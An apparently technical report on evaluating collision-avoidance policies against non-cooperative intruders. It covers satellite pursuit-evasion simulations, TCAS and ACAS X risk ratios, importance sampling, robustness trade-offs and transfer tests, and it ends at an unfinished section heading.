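An active satellite can invalidate a forecast by manoeuvring, even when its operator has no hostile intent. Kim and colleagues cite regulatory reports that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres between June 2025 and May 2026, or nearly a thousand a day. In 2019 the European Space Agency had to move its Aeolus satellite away from a Starlink satellite because the operators had failed to coordinate in time.

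Kim and colleagues' method plans jointly for two satellites whose operators can exchange information only after both have passed over a ground station. In simulation, it worked nearly as well as continuous contact, with 28.5% fewer exchanges. The method requires both operators to follow the joint plan, which a non-cooperative neighbour will not do.

Some satellites approach others without explanation. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) reports more than six cases between January 2024 and March 2025 in which Chinese or Russian satellites manoeuvred close to those of other nations without warning. *I Can Hear You Coming* (Mehlman and Falco, 2025) uses US tracking data that includes two Russian approaches in geostationary orbit. Luch/Olymp came within 8.2 kilometres of the communications satellite Intelsat 37e in October 2022, and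 its successor came within 4.5 kilometres of a Eutelsat satellite in January 2024.

Tracking data show that these satellites manoeuvred and roughly how close they came, but not why. Inspection, eavesdropping and rehearsal for an attack could all produce the same path, and Eddy and colleagues note that an observer cannot easily tell whether such an approach is benign. In March 2025, the US Space Force was interpreting movements when it described Chinese satellites as practising "dogfighting". All these satellites are non-cooperative intruders, but calling any of them adversarial requires an inference about intent.

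### Thrust, fuel and late information

For two satellites close together, engineers describe motion relative to a point on a circular orbit. Let x be the distance outward from Earth, y the distance forward along the orbit and z the distance sideways. Then

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + uₓ

ÿ = −2nẋ + u_y

z̈ = −n²z + u_z

Here n is the angle the orbit covers per second and u is the acceleration from the thrusters. When u is zero, the equations describe unpowered drift, known as a *natural motion trajectory*. The terms with 2n couple forward and outward motion, which is why a forward push eventually makes the satellite fall behind. The equations are approximate, and become less accurate as the satellites move farther from the reference point.

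Because the equations are linear, the separation between two satellites depends on the difference between their thrusts. A pursuer with equal thrust can therefore cancel every manoeuvre it detects by copying it, just as the intruder in the last section could copy every climb. The pursuer, however, can do this only while its propellant lasts.

Eddy and colleagues simulated a pursuit game in which one satellite tries to come within a set distance of another before time runs out. Each satellite has a limit on thrust per step and another on total speed change. They tried 90 combinations of thrust, fuel and other capabilities, with several planning methods on each side. The ratio of the two propellant budgets decided most encounters. Against five of the six evaders, switching the pursuer's planning method changed the chance of capture by ten percentage points or more in at most 15 of the 90 combinations.

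Planning mattered much more in a second game, in which a guard satellite protects a third object from an attacker. Where the attacker could reach the object, a better guard policy raised the defence rate by at least ten points in 56 to 74 of the combinations.

A satellite a few kilometres away on a different orbit may need more propellant to intercept a target than one much farther away on a similar orbit. In his US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Design Strategies and Tactics to Defeat Co-Orbital Anti-Satellite Capabilities*, Hanlon (2018) therefore ranks threats by the speed change needed to reach the target. His simulated defender thrusts along its orbit while the intercept is still distant, because the resulting drift needs time to build up. It switches to thrusting towards or away from Earth when less than 15% of an orbit remains before the intercept. Against an identical pursuer,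 the defender escaped with 30 to 50% less fuel than the pursuer used.

An intruder could also drain a target's fuel by making repeated approaches that it never intends to complete.

Delays in tracking data also help the intruder. The public US catalogue updates each object's orbit one to several times a day. If an intruder changes its forward speed by one metre per second just after an update, it will be about 130 kilometres from its forecast position 12 hours later. An ownship with its own sensors has fresher data, but Eddy and colleagues assume that sensor error grows with range, and their narrow-view sensor can lose the target.

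Even in this adversarial simulator, the tracking filter treats the opponent's thrust as a random draw centred on zero, much like the pilot accelerations in ACAS X. A pursuer that keeps thrusting in one direction will therefore tend to bias the estimate in the same direction at every step.

### An evader trained against two pursuers

In *Satellite Chasers*, Mehlman and Falco (2024) train a satellite, the evader, to complete a task while two pursuers try to stop it. The evader must come within three metres of a goal about 40 metres away and then return to its starting point. The pursuers win by ramming the evader or blocking its path, and the evader fails if it comes within a metre of either pursuer.

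The evader has access to its goal's position, but it can detect obstacles only within ten metres. Its sensor divides the surrounding space into sectors and records the distance to the nearest object in each. The pursuers always have access to the positions of the evader and its goal. All three satellites have the same mass and other physical properties.

The evader first learns to reach a goal among stationary obstacles, whose number gradually increases to five. Two pursuer policies then learn to stop the evader, whose own policy stays fixed. Finally, the evader trains against the pursuer policies, which now stay fixed. In each training episode, the program picks one of the two pursuer policies at random, and both pursuers use it.

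Two pursuers trained separately may end up with the same trick, which would leave the evader unprepared for any other. Mehlman and Falco discourage this with an extra term in the pursuers' training loss, rather than a reward in the game:

extra loss = α · (c − D)²

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how differently the two policies would act in the same situation and is zero if they act identically. The term is smallest when D equals the constant c, which was 1. If both policies drew their thrust from bell curves of the same width, D would be 1 when the curves' centres were about 1.4 standard deviations apart. The weight α shrinks to zero before the evader's second stage begins, so the term encourages early exploration but does not keep the policies different afterwards.

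For the tests, Mehlman and Falco hand-coded two pursuers that the evader had never encountered. One tried to collide with the evader and the other tried to block its path to the goal. Every test episode included both.

| Evader | Reached goal and returned | Reached goal only | Did not reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional path planner (EVADE) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Trained on stationary obstacles only | 7.3% | 34.0% | 58.7% |
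| Trained against one pursuer policy | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Trained against two policies | 36.5% | 28% | 35.5% |
| Two policies with the extra loss, ordinary output layer | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Two policies with the extra loss, periodic output layer (full method) | 48.5% | 22.5% | 29% |

The results support training against moving opponents. An evader trained only with stationary obstacles completed the task 7.3% of the time. Training against one pursuer policy raised that to 26%, and adding a second policy raised it by another 10.5 percentage points.

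The evidence for the extra loss is weaker. It added only 3.5 points when the pursuers' networks had an ordinary output layer. The larger gain came with a periodic output layer, which Mehlman and Falco introduced to keep training stable when the loss pushes the policies apart. They did not test that layer without the extra loss, so it is unclear how much the layer itself contributed.

The conventional planner's complete failure is weak evidence of how good the learned method is, because its designers built it for passive obstacles and assumed that a safe path always exists. The full method also failed to complete more than half its missions, but those failures include runs in which the evader was blocked until time ran out, as well as collisions.

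The hand-written pursuers were new to the evader, but they had the same aims as the trained ones, with the same dynamics and equal physical capabilities. Mehlman and Falco did not train a new pursuer against the finished evader, which would have been a harder test because such a pursuer could look for that evader's weaknesses. If fuel matters as much in this game as in the one Eddy and colleagues studied, the success rates could also be very different against a pursuer with a larger fuel tank.

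### Locating the pursuer by its radio

Mehlman and Falco's 2025 system, "Cat & Mouse", deals with an intruder (the cat) that is too far away for the ownship (the mouse) to sense. The mouse tries to stay at least 20 kilometres from the cat while using as little fuel as possible and remaining near its original orbit. Friendly satellites in lower orbits locate the cat by picking up its radio transmissions.

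The method compares the times at which a signal reaches different receivers. If the signal reaches one receiver ten microseconds later than another, it has travelled about three kilometres farther. Several such differences together determine the cat's position. Instead of simulating this calculation in full, Mehlman and Falco added random error to the true position. The spread of that error equalled the theoretical minimum for the method, so a real system would probably be somewhat less accurate.

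The accuracy depends heavily on the number of receivers. With 60 satellites, the average errors were 4.7 and 2.4 kilometres along two axes and 37.9 kilometres along the third, mainly because of occasional very large errors. The 37.9-kilometre average is almost twice the distance the mouse is trying to keep. With 100 satellites, every error was below 250 metres, but Mehlman and Falco consider a constellation that large unrealistic. The method also can't update the cat's position if the cat stops transmitting.

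A neural network uses the mouse's motion and recent estimates of the cat's position to output where the mouse should move. In flight, an additional rule determines from the estimated distance to the cat whether the mouse moves there, holds its position or returns to its original orbit.

The cat in training had no thrust and drifted past from random starting points, so the network trained on many different paths but never against an opponent that responded. The test cat replayed the two Luch approaches, reconstructed from catalogue entries that were often many hours apart. As in replayed aircraft encounters, the cat followed its recorded path whatever the mouse did.

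Mehlman and Falco compared the network with two other methods over 300 runs per method. The scores are total rewards, so they do not measure the share of successful escapes.

| Method | Intelsat approach | Eutelsat approach |
|---|---|---|
| Single calculated burn | 135 ± 31 | 143 ± 24 |
| Step-by-step search for the best position | 807 ± 23 | 568 ± 35 |
| Learned policy | 821 ± 33 | 610 ± 38 |

The single burn scored badly because it carried the mouse more than 50 kilometres from its original orbit, which ended the episode, even though the mouse spent the least time near the cat and used the least fuel with this method. The comparison with the step-by-step search is more informative. The learned policy leads that search by less than one standard deviation in the first approach and by only slightly more than one in the second.

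Neither project flew its policy on a spacecraft. The opponents across both were two trained pursuer policies, two hand-written ones, a drifting object and two recorded paths. These are enough to show that the training methods work in simulation, but they cover only a small part of what a determined operator could do.

### Why there is no encounter model for hostile satellites

The aircraft encounter models rest on months of radar tracks from across the United States, but Eddy and colleagues counted little more than six unexplained approaches in orbit in 15 months. If no intruder came within one kilometre in six independent approaches, the probability that an approach comes that close could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real approaches are not even independent, because the same satellite and operator may account for several of them.

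The public record is also incomplete. The US catalogue leaves out data on sensitive satellites, and Luna and colleagues note that many operators treat their manoeuvres as proprietary. The recorded approaches are not labelled by intent, so a model fitted to them would mix inspections with possible rehearsals for an attack. They also provide little evidence of how an intruder would respond if its target tried to escape, which is the information an evasion policy most needs.

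More years of tracking would help designers model ordinary approaches, but a hostile operator can change tactics once a defender's model becomes known. Designers can instead assume limits on what the hostile satellite can physically do, as in a pursuit-evasion game. Analysts may be able to estimate a satellite's thrust from its past manoeuvres, but its remaining propellant is harder to estimate. The relative amounts of propellant on the two satellites decided most of the pursuits that Eddy and colleagues simulated.

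## Scoring ordinary encounters, and what the score leaves out

Aircraft engineers have an encounter model for ordinary traffic, though nobody has one for hostile satellites. They use the model to score a finished policy, regardless of what assumption about the intruder was used to plan it. The score measures the policy's nominal performance and gives little information about how it handles intruders that are rare in traffic or absent from it.

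### Each encounter with and without the system

Engineers simulate each encounter twice, once with the collision avoidance system and once without. Both runs use the same random numbers, so the aircraft follow identical paths until the pilot responds to an advisory, and any difference in the outcome comes from the system.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared TCAS with their own 2010 logic in 500,000 encounters with an intruder that had a transponder but no avoidance system. They sorted the results into six outcomes, which the table gives per 100,000 encounters.

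| Outcome | TCAS | 2010 logic |
|---|---|---|
| No alert, no NMAC | 48,900 | 86,900 |
| Alert, but no NMAC would have occurred anyway | 50,800 | 12,800 |
| Alert prevents an NMAC | 293 | 288 |
| Alert fails to prevent an NMAC | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| NMAC without any alert | 0 | 6.3 |
| Alert causes an NMAC | 3.6 | 8.5 |

The usual summary of such results is the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

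The risk ratio is 0 for a system that prevents every NMAC and 1 for a system that makes no difference. Without a system, about 299 of the 100,000 encounters end in an NMAC. With TCAS, just under 10 do, for a risk ratio of 3.2%. With the 2010 logic, about 19 do, for a risk ratio of 6.4%.

Those counts leave out altimeter bias. When Kochenderfer and colleagues included it, the risk ratios rose to 5.5% and 13.6%, nearly doubling TCAS's score and more than doubling the other. Nearly half of the risk that remained with TCAS came from NMACs caused by its advisories.

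### Eightfold and 62-fold

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. Each factor is the inverse of the corresponding risk ratio. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports matching figures from 500,000 simulated encounters.

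| Encounter | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder has no TCAS | 12.45% | 12.29% |
| Both have TCAS, one crew does not respond | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| Both have TCAS and both crews respond | 1.61% | 1.59% |

If one of the two crews ignores its advisory, the remaining risk is six times higher.

The risk ratio also depends on the traffic in the encounter model. In the US model, 60 to 75% of aircraft in encounters are flying level, compared with 35 to 55% in the European one. TCAS performs worse when an intruder is climbing or descending, because it tracks the intruder's altitude less accurately, so it gets a better risk ratio in the US model. But a system can have the better risk ratio in the airspace with more NMACs. US aircraft meet about once every 61 flight hours, compared with once every 432 in Europe, so without TCAS the US model gives one NMAC in about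 20,000 flight hours and the European model one in about 155,000.

The risk ratio also depends on which recorded encounters are used. Lincoln Laboratory built the US model from 393,077 encounters, selecting one-on-one encounters that TCAS would be expected to resolve safely. The risk ratio is therefore an average over the kind of situation TCAS was built for.

Risk ratios can differ even between studies from the same laboratory. Espindle and colleagues report 12.29% for TCAS version 7.1 against an intruder without TCAS, while Kochenderfer and colleagues report 5.5%, although both used encounters based on nine months of US radar data. Risk ratios are more reliable for comparing two systems in one simulation than for comparing results across studies.

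### Unnecessary alerts, reversals and crossings

A system could lower its risk ratio by alerting in nearly every encounter, so engineers also count the alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that TCAS alerted in 51% of their simulated encounters and the 2010 logic in 13%. They call an alert unnecessary if the same encounter without the system would not have ended in an NMAC. By that definition, more than 99% of the TCAS alerts and about 98% of the 2010 logic's alerts were unnecessary.

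These percentages look worse than they are, because only about one encounter in 321 would have ended in an NMAC, and neither the system nor the crew can tell in advance which one. An alert that turns a 150-foot miss into a 600-foot miss also counts as unnecessary, even though the extra separation is desirable.

Engineers can plot the trade-off between safety and alert frequency by changing the penalty for alerting and rerunning the simulated encounters at each setting. In a simplified simulation by Kochenderfer and colleagues, about 80% of encounters ended without a conflict even when the system never alerted. Frequent alerting raised this to as much as 99%. The curve shows how many extra alerts each gain in safety requires, but the designer must decide how many are acceptable.

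Two other measures count reversals and crossings. Katz and colleagues consider it critical for pilots' trust that both are infrequent. A *crossing* is an advisory that takes the ownship through the intruder's altitude before the closest approach, though this can be the safest course.

### Importance sampling

NMACs are so rare that random sampling wastes most of the simulations. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, engineers would have to simulate billions of encounters. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by deliberately drawing more of the dangerous encounters and then correcting for having done so. Each encounter gets a weight:

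weight = probability under the traffic model ÷ probability under the sampling method

The estimated NMAC probability is the sum of the weights of all encounters that ended in an NMAC, divided by the number of encounters simulated.

For example, suppose that NMACs happen only when the intruder descends steeply, that one intruder in 1,000 does so, and that 10% of those encounters end in an NMAC. The true probability is one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 encounters will contain about one NMAC, but could easily contain none or three. If the engineer instead makes half of the 10,000 intruders descend steeply, about 500 encounters will end in an NMAC. Each of these has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4% of the estimate, which ordinary sampling would need more than five million encounters to match.

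Choosing which encounters to favour is the hard part. Katz and colleagues describe the *cross-entropy method*, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds so that engineers do not have to guess.

Importance sampling reduces the computation needed to get an estimate from the traffic model, but it cannot correct errors in the model. If steep descents actually occur in one encounter in 200, the estimate above is five times too low, however many encounters the engineer simulates. The numerator of the weight is the encounter's probability under the traffic model, and there are no traffic records from which to estimate that probability for an adversarial intruder.

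### Rare cases disappear in the average

Suppose one encounter in a million involves an adversarial intruder, and a system gets through three million simulated encounters without an NMAC. An engineer can then be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below about one in a million. But only about three of those encounters involve an adversarial intruder, and avoiding an NMAC in all three is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 63% against such intruders.

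A system that failed against every adversarial intruder, and never otherwise, would have an overall failure rate of exactly one in a million. It would still have a 5% chance of passing the test, because there is a 5% chance that the three million encounters include no adversarial intruder.

To show with the same confidence that the system fails against fewer than 1% of adversarial intruders, the engineer needs to simulate about 300 encounters with them without a failure. A separate test can simulate these encounters directly, while sampling from traffic would take about 300 million simulations to produce that many.

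The risk ratio can also barely reflect flaws that involve no hostility. Version 7.0 of TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an advisory, as at Überlingen, and some pilots followed its "adjust vertical speed" instruction in the wrong direction. FlightGlobal reports a European analysis that put the risk from these two flaws at one mid-air collision every three years in European airspace, more than 25 times the tolerable rate. Version 7.1 corrected both, but Espindle and colleagues found that the risk ratio when both crews responded improved only from 1.61% to 1.59%.

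The European figure is an absolute rate for a different airspace, so the two results do not contradict each other. But an engineer who had only the two risk ratios might well have decided that the upgrade was not worthwhile. Espindle and colleagues also reported a more revealing result. In encounters where the new version changed the vertical separation, the separation increased 91% of the time.

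Engineers have long tested difficult encounters separately. Chludzinski (1999) analysed about two million encounters for an earlier TCAS upgrade. These encounters had speeds and accelerations somewhat beyond those typical of traffic, and manoeuvres timed to be as awkward as possible for TCAS. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes tests of the later upgrade using the same encounter generator, in addition to the traffic-based study.

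### An adversary has no fixed frequency

An engineer can measure how often pilots level off after a climb, and the rate will be much the same next year, because pilots level off when they reach their assigned altitude, whatever avoidance system the other aircraft carries. But an attacker's behaviour depends on that system. People may stop trying to ram aircraft if attempts fail, or copy an attempt that succeeds.

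Suppose a system fails in one in a million ordinary encounters and in half of all encounters with an adversarial intruder. If one encounter in a million is adversarial, the overall failure rate is 1.5 in a million. If one in 10,000 is adversarial, the overall failure rate is about 51 in a million, which is 34 times higher, although the system's failure rate against each kind of intruder has not changed.

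Ordinary traffic changes too, as the differences between the US and European models suggest, but engineers can update a traffic model with new radar data. Data on attacks from before a system enters service may be a poor guide to the attacks it faces once attackers have had time to study it.

### Optimisation favours the model's errors

A designer who picks the best-scoring policy from many candidates tends to pick one whose score is too favourable. Suppose 100 policies all truly fail in 1% of encounters, and errors in the model shift each estimate randomly, typically by about 0.2 percentage points. The policy with the best score will appear to fail in only about 0.5% of encounters, because it is the one with the most favourable error.

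Dynamic programming, the method behind ACAS X, compares far more than 100 policies. If the model underestimates how often intruders make a certain manoeuvre, the method will select actions that are safe only when that manoeuvre is rare, such as waiting beside an intruder at the same altitude in the hope that the two aircraft drift apart. A hand-written rule may also be wrong, but nobody has searched through millions of alternatives for the one that benefits most from the model's mistakes.

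Kochenderfer and colleagues prove that, under the planner's own model, no policy with the same alert rate as the optimal one has fewer conflicts. This guarantee does not apply under a different model. In the encounters based on radar data, the 2010 logic left more than twice as much risk as TCAS, though it alerted only a quarter as often. Model errors only partly explain this, because the 2010 logic also could not change its first advisory.

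Testing on a richer traffic model exposes some of these errors, but only where the two models differ. Neither model includes an intruder that pursues the aircraft, so a policy that relies on intruders not doing so can score well in both. An engineer has to test the policy against a pursuing intruder to measure how much worse it performs.

### The price of robustness

Even if the score were perfectly accurate, the best policy in ordinary traffic might not be the best against a difficult intruder. As an illustration, let p be the probability that the intruder turns towards the ownship, and suppose that policy A avoids an NMAC with probability 0.999 − 0.5p and the more cautious policy B with probability 0.97 − 0.05p.

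| Probability that the intruder turns in | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.970 |
| 0.02 | 0.989 | 0.969 |
| 0.3 | 0.849 | 0.955 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.920 |

At p = 0.02, policy B fails almost three times as often as policy A, so a test on ordinary encounters correctly ranks policy A higher. At p = 0.3, policy A fails more than three times as often as policy B. A larger sample at p = 0.02 would not change the first ranking, because it is correct for that value of p.

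The *price of robustness* is the nominal performance that a designer gives up to get a better result in bad conditions. Here it is two percentage points at p = 0.02. In other cases it may be extra alerts, longer routes or more propellant use.

Training a policy for robustness can also have almost no effect on its safety in ordinary conditions. The drone policy that Zongo and colleagues trained against falsified positions was about as safe as the ordinary policy when the data were correct. A designer can find out how much safety a robust policy gives up, if any, only by testing both policies with both correct and falsified data.

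### Tuning ACAS X for parallel approaches

At some airports, aircraft land side by side on parallel runways, and an aircraft turning to line up with its own runway can look as if it is about to hit its neighbour. The MIT thesis *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) notes that 92.6% of the TCAS manoeuvre instructions around San Francisco over six months came during such approaches. Pilots often respond by switching the instructions off.

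Smith tuned ACAS Xo, a variant of ACAS X for special procedures, to alert less often without reducing protection. He used 100,000 encounters assembled from recorded approaches to runways 3,000 feet apart. These included three kinds of blunder, each occurring once per 100 approaches: joining at the wrong altitude, lining up with the wrong runway, and breaking away towards the other aircraft. That rate was chosen to give the system enough severe blunders to deal with, and is not an estimate of how often pilots make them.

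An automated search tried 120 combinations of five settings and kept the one with the lowest value of

0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × unnecessary alert rate

The unnecessary alert rate here is the share of encounters without an NMAC in which the system still alerted. Smith then tested the result on two more sets of encounters from a statistical model of final approaches, one with many blunders and one with none of the three kinds.

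| Test encounters | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS Xo | Unnecessary alerts, TCAS | Unnecessary alerts, ACAS Xo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded approaches with blunders (used for tuning) | 0.49% | 0.14% | 35.8% | 12.9% |
| Modelled approaches with blunders | 0.23% | 0.11% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Modelled approaches without them | 10.9% | 1.9% | 18.1% | 4.2% |

The reduction in alerts is large in all three sets. The evidence for better safety is weaker, because the two sets with blunders produced so few failures. In the tuning set, ACAS Xo left 2 of 1,429 NMACs and TCAS left 7. In the modelled set with blunders, ACAS Xo left 1 of 877 and TCAS left 2. The difference was clearest in the set without blunders, where ACAS Xo left 3 of 156 and TCAS left 17.

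A separate model of normal operations contained no NMACs, so every alert in it was unnecessary. It varied the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and their navigation accuracy. In the least favourable combinations, TCAS alerted up to about 35% of the time and ACAS Xo about 6%.

For each severity of blunder, Smith also searched for the speeds and starting positions that left the least time to alert, assuming a five-second pilot delay. The intruder either veered off at a fixed angle or turned at a fixed rate, and did not react to the ownship.

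ACAS Xo failed in the worst geometry once the angle exceeded 45 degrees or the turn rate exceeded two degrees per second. In one simulated turn of three degrees per second, which Smith considers a reasonable blunder to plan for, an alert within nine seconds would have prevented the NMAC. ACAS Xo alerted after ten seconds, and the aircraft passed with 63 feet of vertical separation. An early enough alert could have prevented an NMAC at every turn rate Smith tried, up to five degrees per second, so the limiting factor was the system and its sensors, not the ownship's climb rate.

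The same settings had left only 2 of 1,429 NMACs in a set deliberately filled with blunders. Random sampling seldom combines a sustained turn with the least favourable speeds and positions, even when blunders are common.

### Would one weighted score do?

A designer could combine ordinary and adversarial encounters into a single score by giving the adversarial ones a weight. Somebody eventually has to choose between policies, and a weighted score makes explicit how much each kind of encounter counts in that choice. With two separate results, a designer can emphasise whichever looks better.

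Smith's thesis shows that explicit weights can be useful. He repeated the search with different weights on the risk ratio and the unnecessary alert rate.

| Weight on risk ratio | Weight on alerts | NMACs left, of 1,429 | Unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 1 | 17.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 2 | 12.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 3 | 12.8% |
| 85% | 15% | 4 | 11.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 8 | 10.3% |

Reducing the remaining NMACs from two to one adds about 4,000 unnecessary alerts per 100,000 encounters. Smith judged that too many and chose the 95% weighting. He could make that judgement only by looking at the NMAC and alert counts separately, and he also checked his choice against his own ranking of the candidates.

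Both of his quantities could at least be measured in the same set of encounters. A score that includes adversarial intruders also needs their share of all encounters, which nobody knows. In the earlier example, changing that share from one in a million to one in 10,000 multiplied the failure rate by 34, so a designer who chooses the share largely determines the score.

A single score also doesn't show what went wrong. Two settings in Smith's search scored almost the same, 0.0125 and 0.0127. The first left one NMAC and alerted unnecessarily in 23.7% of encounters, while the second left 12 NMACs and alerted unnecessarily in 9.4%. An engineer who saw only the scores could not tell that the first needs fewer alerts and the second needs earlier or better ones.

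Separate results can also make the unknown frequency easier to deal with. Policies A and B are equally good when the probability of an intruder turning in is about 6.4%, so the designer does not need the exact probability, only a reason to believe it is above or below 6.4%.

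## Testing a policy against an intruder it was not designed for

A *transfer test* measures how well a policy copes with intruder behaviour its designer did not plan for. The engineer changes only the intruder model and calculates how the same policy performs. The engineer then computes a second policy for the new model to find out how much better the ownship could have done.

Even a policy with a mathematical guarantee needs this test. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) that such guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. Against an intruder outside the model, the policy may perform slightly worse or much worse.

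### Freezing the policy

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, calculate a fixed policy's score under a new model by working backwards from the end of the encounter:

M(s) = m(s, π(s)) + Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) M(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the frozen policy takes in state s, and T now contains the transition probabilities of the test model. The engineer chooses the function m according to what they want to measure. To get the probability of an NMAC, for example, they set m to 1 in an NMAC state and 0 elsewhere. The calculation is otherwise the same as the dynamic programming that produced the policy, except that it uses the policy's action in each state instead of searching for the best one.

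One run of the calculation gives the NMAC probability from every starting state. For a model with 8.7 million states, this takes eight seconds, whereas simulating each starting state for one minute would take 17 years. If the test model gives probabilities as ranges, the calculation uses the least favourable values within those ranges at each step.

The toy problem from the earlier sections illustrates the comparison. The two aircraft are level with two seconds left, and the penalty is 0.1 per second for an advisory and 1 for a conflict. The table adds a third intruder, a pursuer that matches every move the ownship makes.

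| Policy designed for | Fixed probabilities | Ranges (worst case) | Pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities: wait, then manoeuvre if still level | 0.225 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| Ranges: manoeuvre at once | 0.2375 | 0.3075 | 1.2 |
| Pursuer: never manoeuvre | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Each row is one frozen policy, and each column is a test against one intruder. In each column, the policy designed for that intruder has the lowest cost.

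The first policy's cost rises from 0.225 to 0.31 when the ranges replace the fixed probabilities. Of this 0.085 increase, 0.0825 comes from the harder problem, because even the best policy for the ranges has a cost of 0.3075. Only the remaining 0.0025 comes from planning for the wrong intruder.

In the pursuer's column, the first policy's cost rises to 1.1, but no policy can do better than 1.0. The policy designed for the pursuer gets that score by issuing no advisories, since an advisory adds to the cost and cannot prevent the conflict. Testing a policy only against an intruder that no policy can escape therefore shows very little about it.

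### Pilots who respond late

In the most complete published table of this kind, the ownship's pilot varies instead of the intruder, but the method is the same. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer optimised three versions of their logic, each for a different pilot, and tested every version with every pilot in half a million encounters from the radar-based traffic model.

One pilot always responds exactly five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The other two each have a one in six chance of responding each second after the first advisory, which also gives an average delay of five seconds. When the advisory changes, one of these two usually stops responding to anything until the new advisory registers, while the other usually carries on with the old manoeuvre.

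The table gives NMACs per million encounters.

| Logic designed for | Fixed delay | Random delay, stops | Random delay, carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 57.8 | 140 | 93.1 |
| Random delay, stops | 58.6 | 71.9 | 64.5 |
| Random delay, carries on | 72.8 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 |

With the pilot it was designed for, the fixed-delay logic has the fewest NMACs in the table. It has 142% more with the pilot who stops responding and 61% more with the one who carries on.

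Unlike in the toy problem, most of the increase comes from using the wrong policy. The logic designed for the pilot who stops has 71.9 NMACs per million with that pilot, so the pilot's behaviour accounts for about 14 of the 82 extra NMACs per million. The other 68 come from using logic designed for a punctual pilot. By the same calculation, the wrong policy accounts for about three-quarters of the increase with the other random pilot.

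This is probably because a logic that relies on a five-second response can wait longer before it alerts. If the pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding each second, about a third of responses take more than five seconds and about one in seven takes more than ten. An alert that leaves just enough time for an average response is too late for these slower ones.

With a punctual pilot, the policy that planned for a random delay was almost as safe as the one that did not. It had 58.6 NMACs per million compared with 57.8, a difference well within the sampling error, but it alerted in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%. TCAS, which also assumes a five-second response, alerted in 47.5% of encounters and still had more than twice as many NMACs with the pilot who stops as with the punctual one.

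### Intruders that accelerate more than expected

*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) addresses the concern that an inaccurate traffic model could leave weaknesses in a system once it is in service. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report a series of tests against intruders the logic was not designed for. Unlike the 2010 version described earlier, their logic can strengthen or reverse an advisory.

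The logic was planned for an intruder whose random vertical accelerations have a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared. It was then tested with standard deviations from 0 to 15, using a million nearly head-on encounters for each. The starting positions would lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if neither aircraft accelerated.

When the intruder did not accelerate, the optimised logic and TCAS both alerted in every encounter and prevented every NMAC. As random acceleration increased, both at first alerted less often, because some aircraft drifted apart by themselves. Both also had more NMACs. The optimised logic alerted least often when the random acceleration was set to 8, the value used in planning. Above that value it performed worse, but still much better than TCAS.

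In a second experiment, the intruder's accelerations stayed at 8 while the value used in planning varied. Planning for larger accelerations led to more alerts and fewer NMACs. A designer who is unsure of the intruder's accelerations can therefore use a high estimate, and the main drawback is unnecessary alerts.

These tests change how strongly the intruder accelerates, but the accelerations remain random and centred on zero. At 15 feet per second squared, the intruder is typically about 750 feet from its forecast altitude after 20 seconds, compared with about 50 feet in the 2010 model. This makes it erratic, but as likely to have moved away from the ownship as towards it.

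Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also replaced the whole intruder model with the one based on radar tracks. In this test they included a *robust* version of the logic, which at each step planned for the worst of three acceleration levels (4, 6 and 8).

| Logic | Penalty for alerting | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | | 1,130 | 92.9% |
| Ordinary optimised logic | 0.01 | 87.5 | 93.2% |
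| Robust logic | 0.01 | 29.5 | 96.3% |
| Robust logic | 0.10 | 290 | 83.1% |

With the same penalty for alerting, the robust logic had a third as many NMACs as the ordinary one and alerted in about three more encounters per hundred. This comparison slightly favours the ordinary logic, because its figure is the lowest among the acceleration levels tried in planning. With the higher penalty, the robust logic alerted less often than TCAS and had about a quarter as many NMACs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe this last improvement as an order of magnitude, but their figures do not support that.

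The result is encouraging because the radar-based model differs from the planner's model in structure as well as in its numbers. However, the result does not show how much of the remaining risk comes from using a policy designed for a different model. Measuring that would require a policy designed for the radar-based model, which has far too many variables for the table method.

The same report shows how much testing a policy on the planner's own model can exaggerate its advantage. In a million head-on encounters drawn from that model, there were 3 NMACs with the optimised logic and 169 with TCAS, a ratio of 56. Only the optimised logic had been designed for that model. In the radar-based encounters, the ratio was 13. The two sets of encounters also differ in other ways, so the change of model may explain only part of the drop.

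### A policy for a narrow range, tested on a wide one

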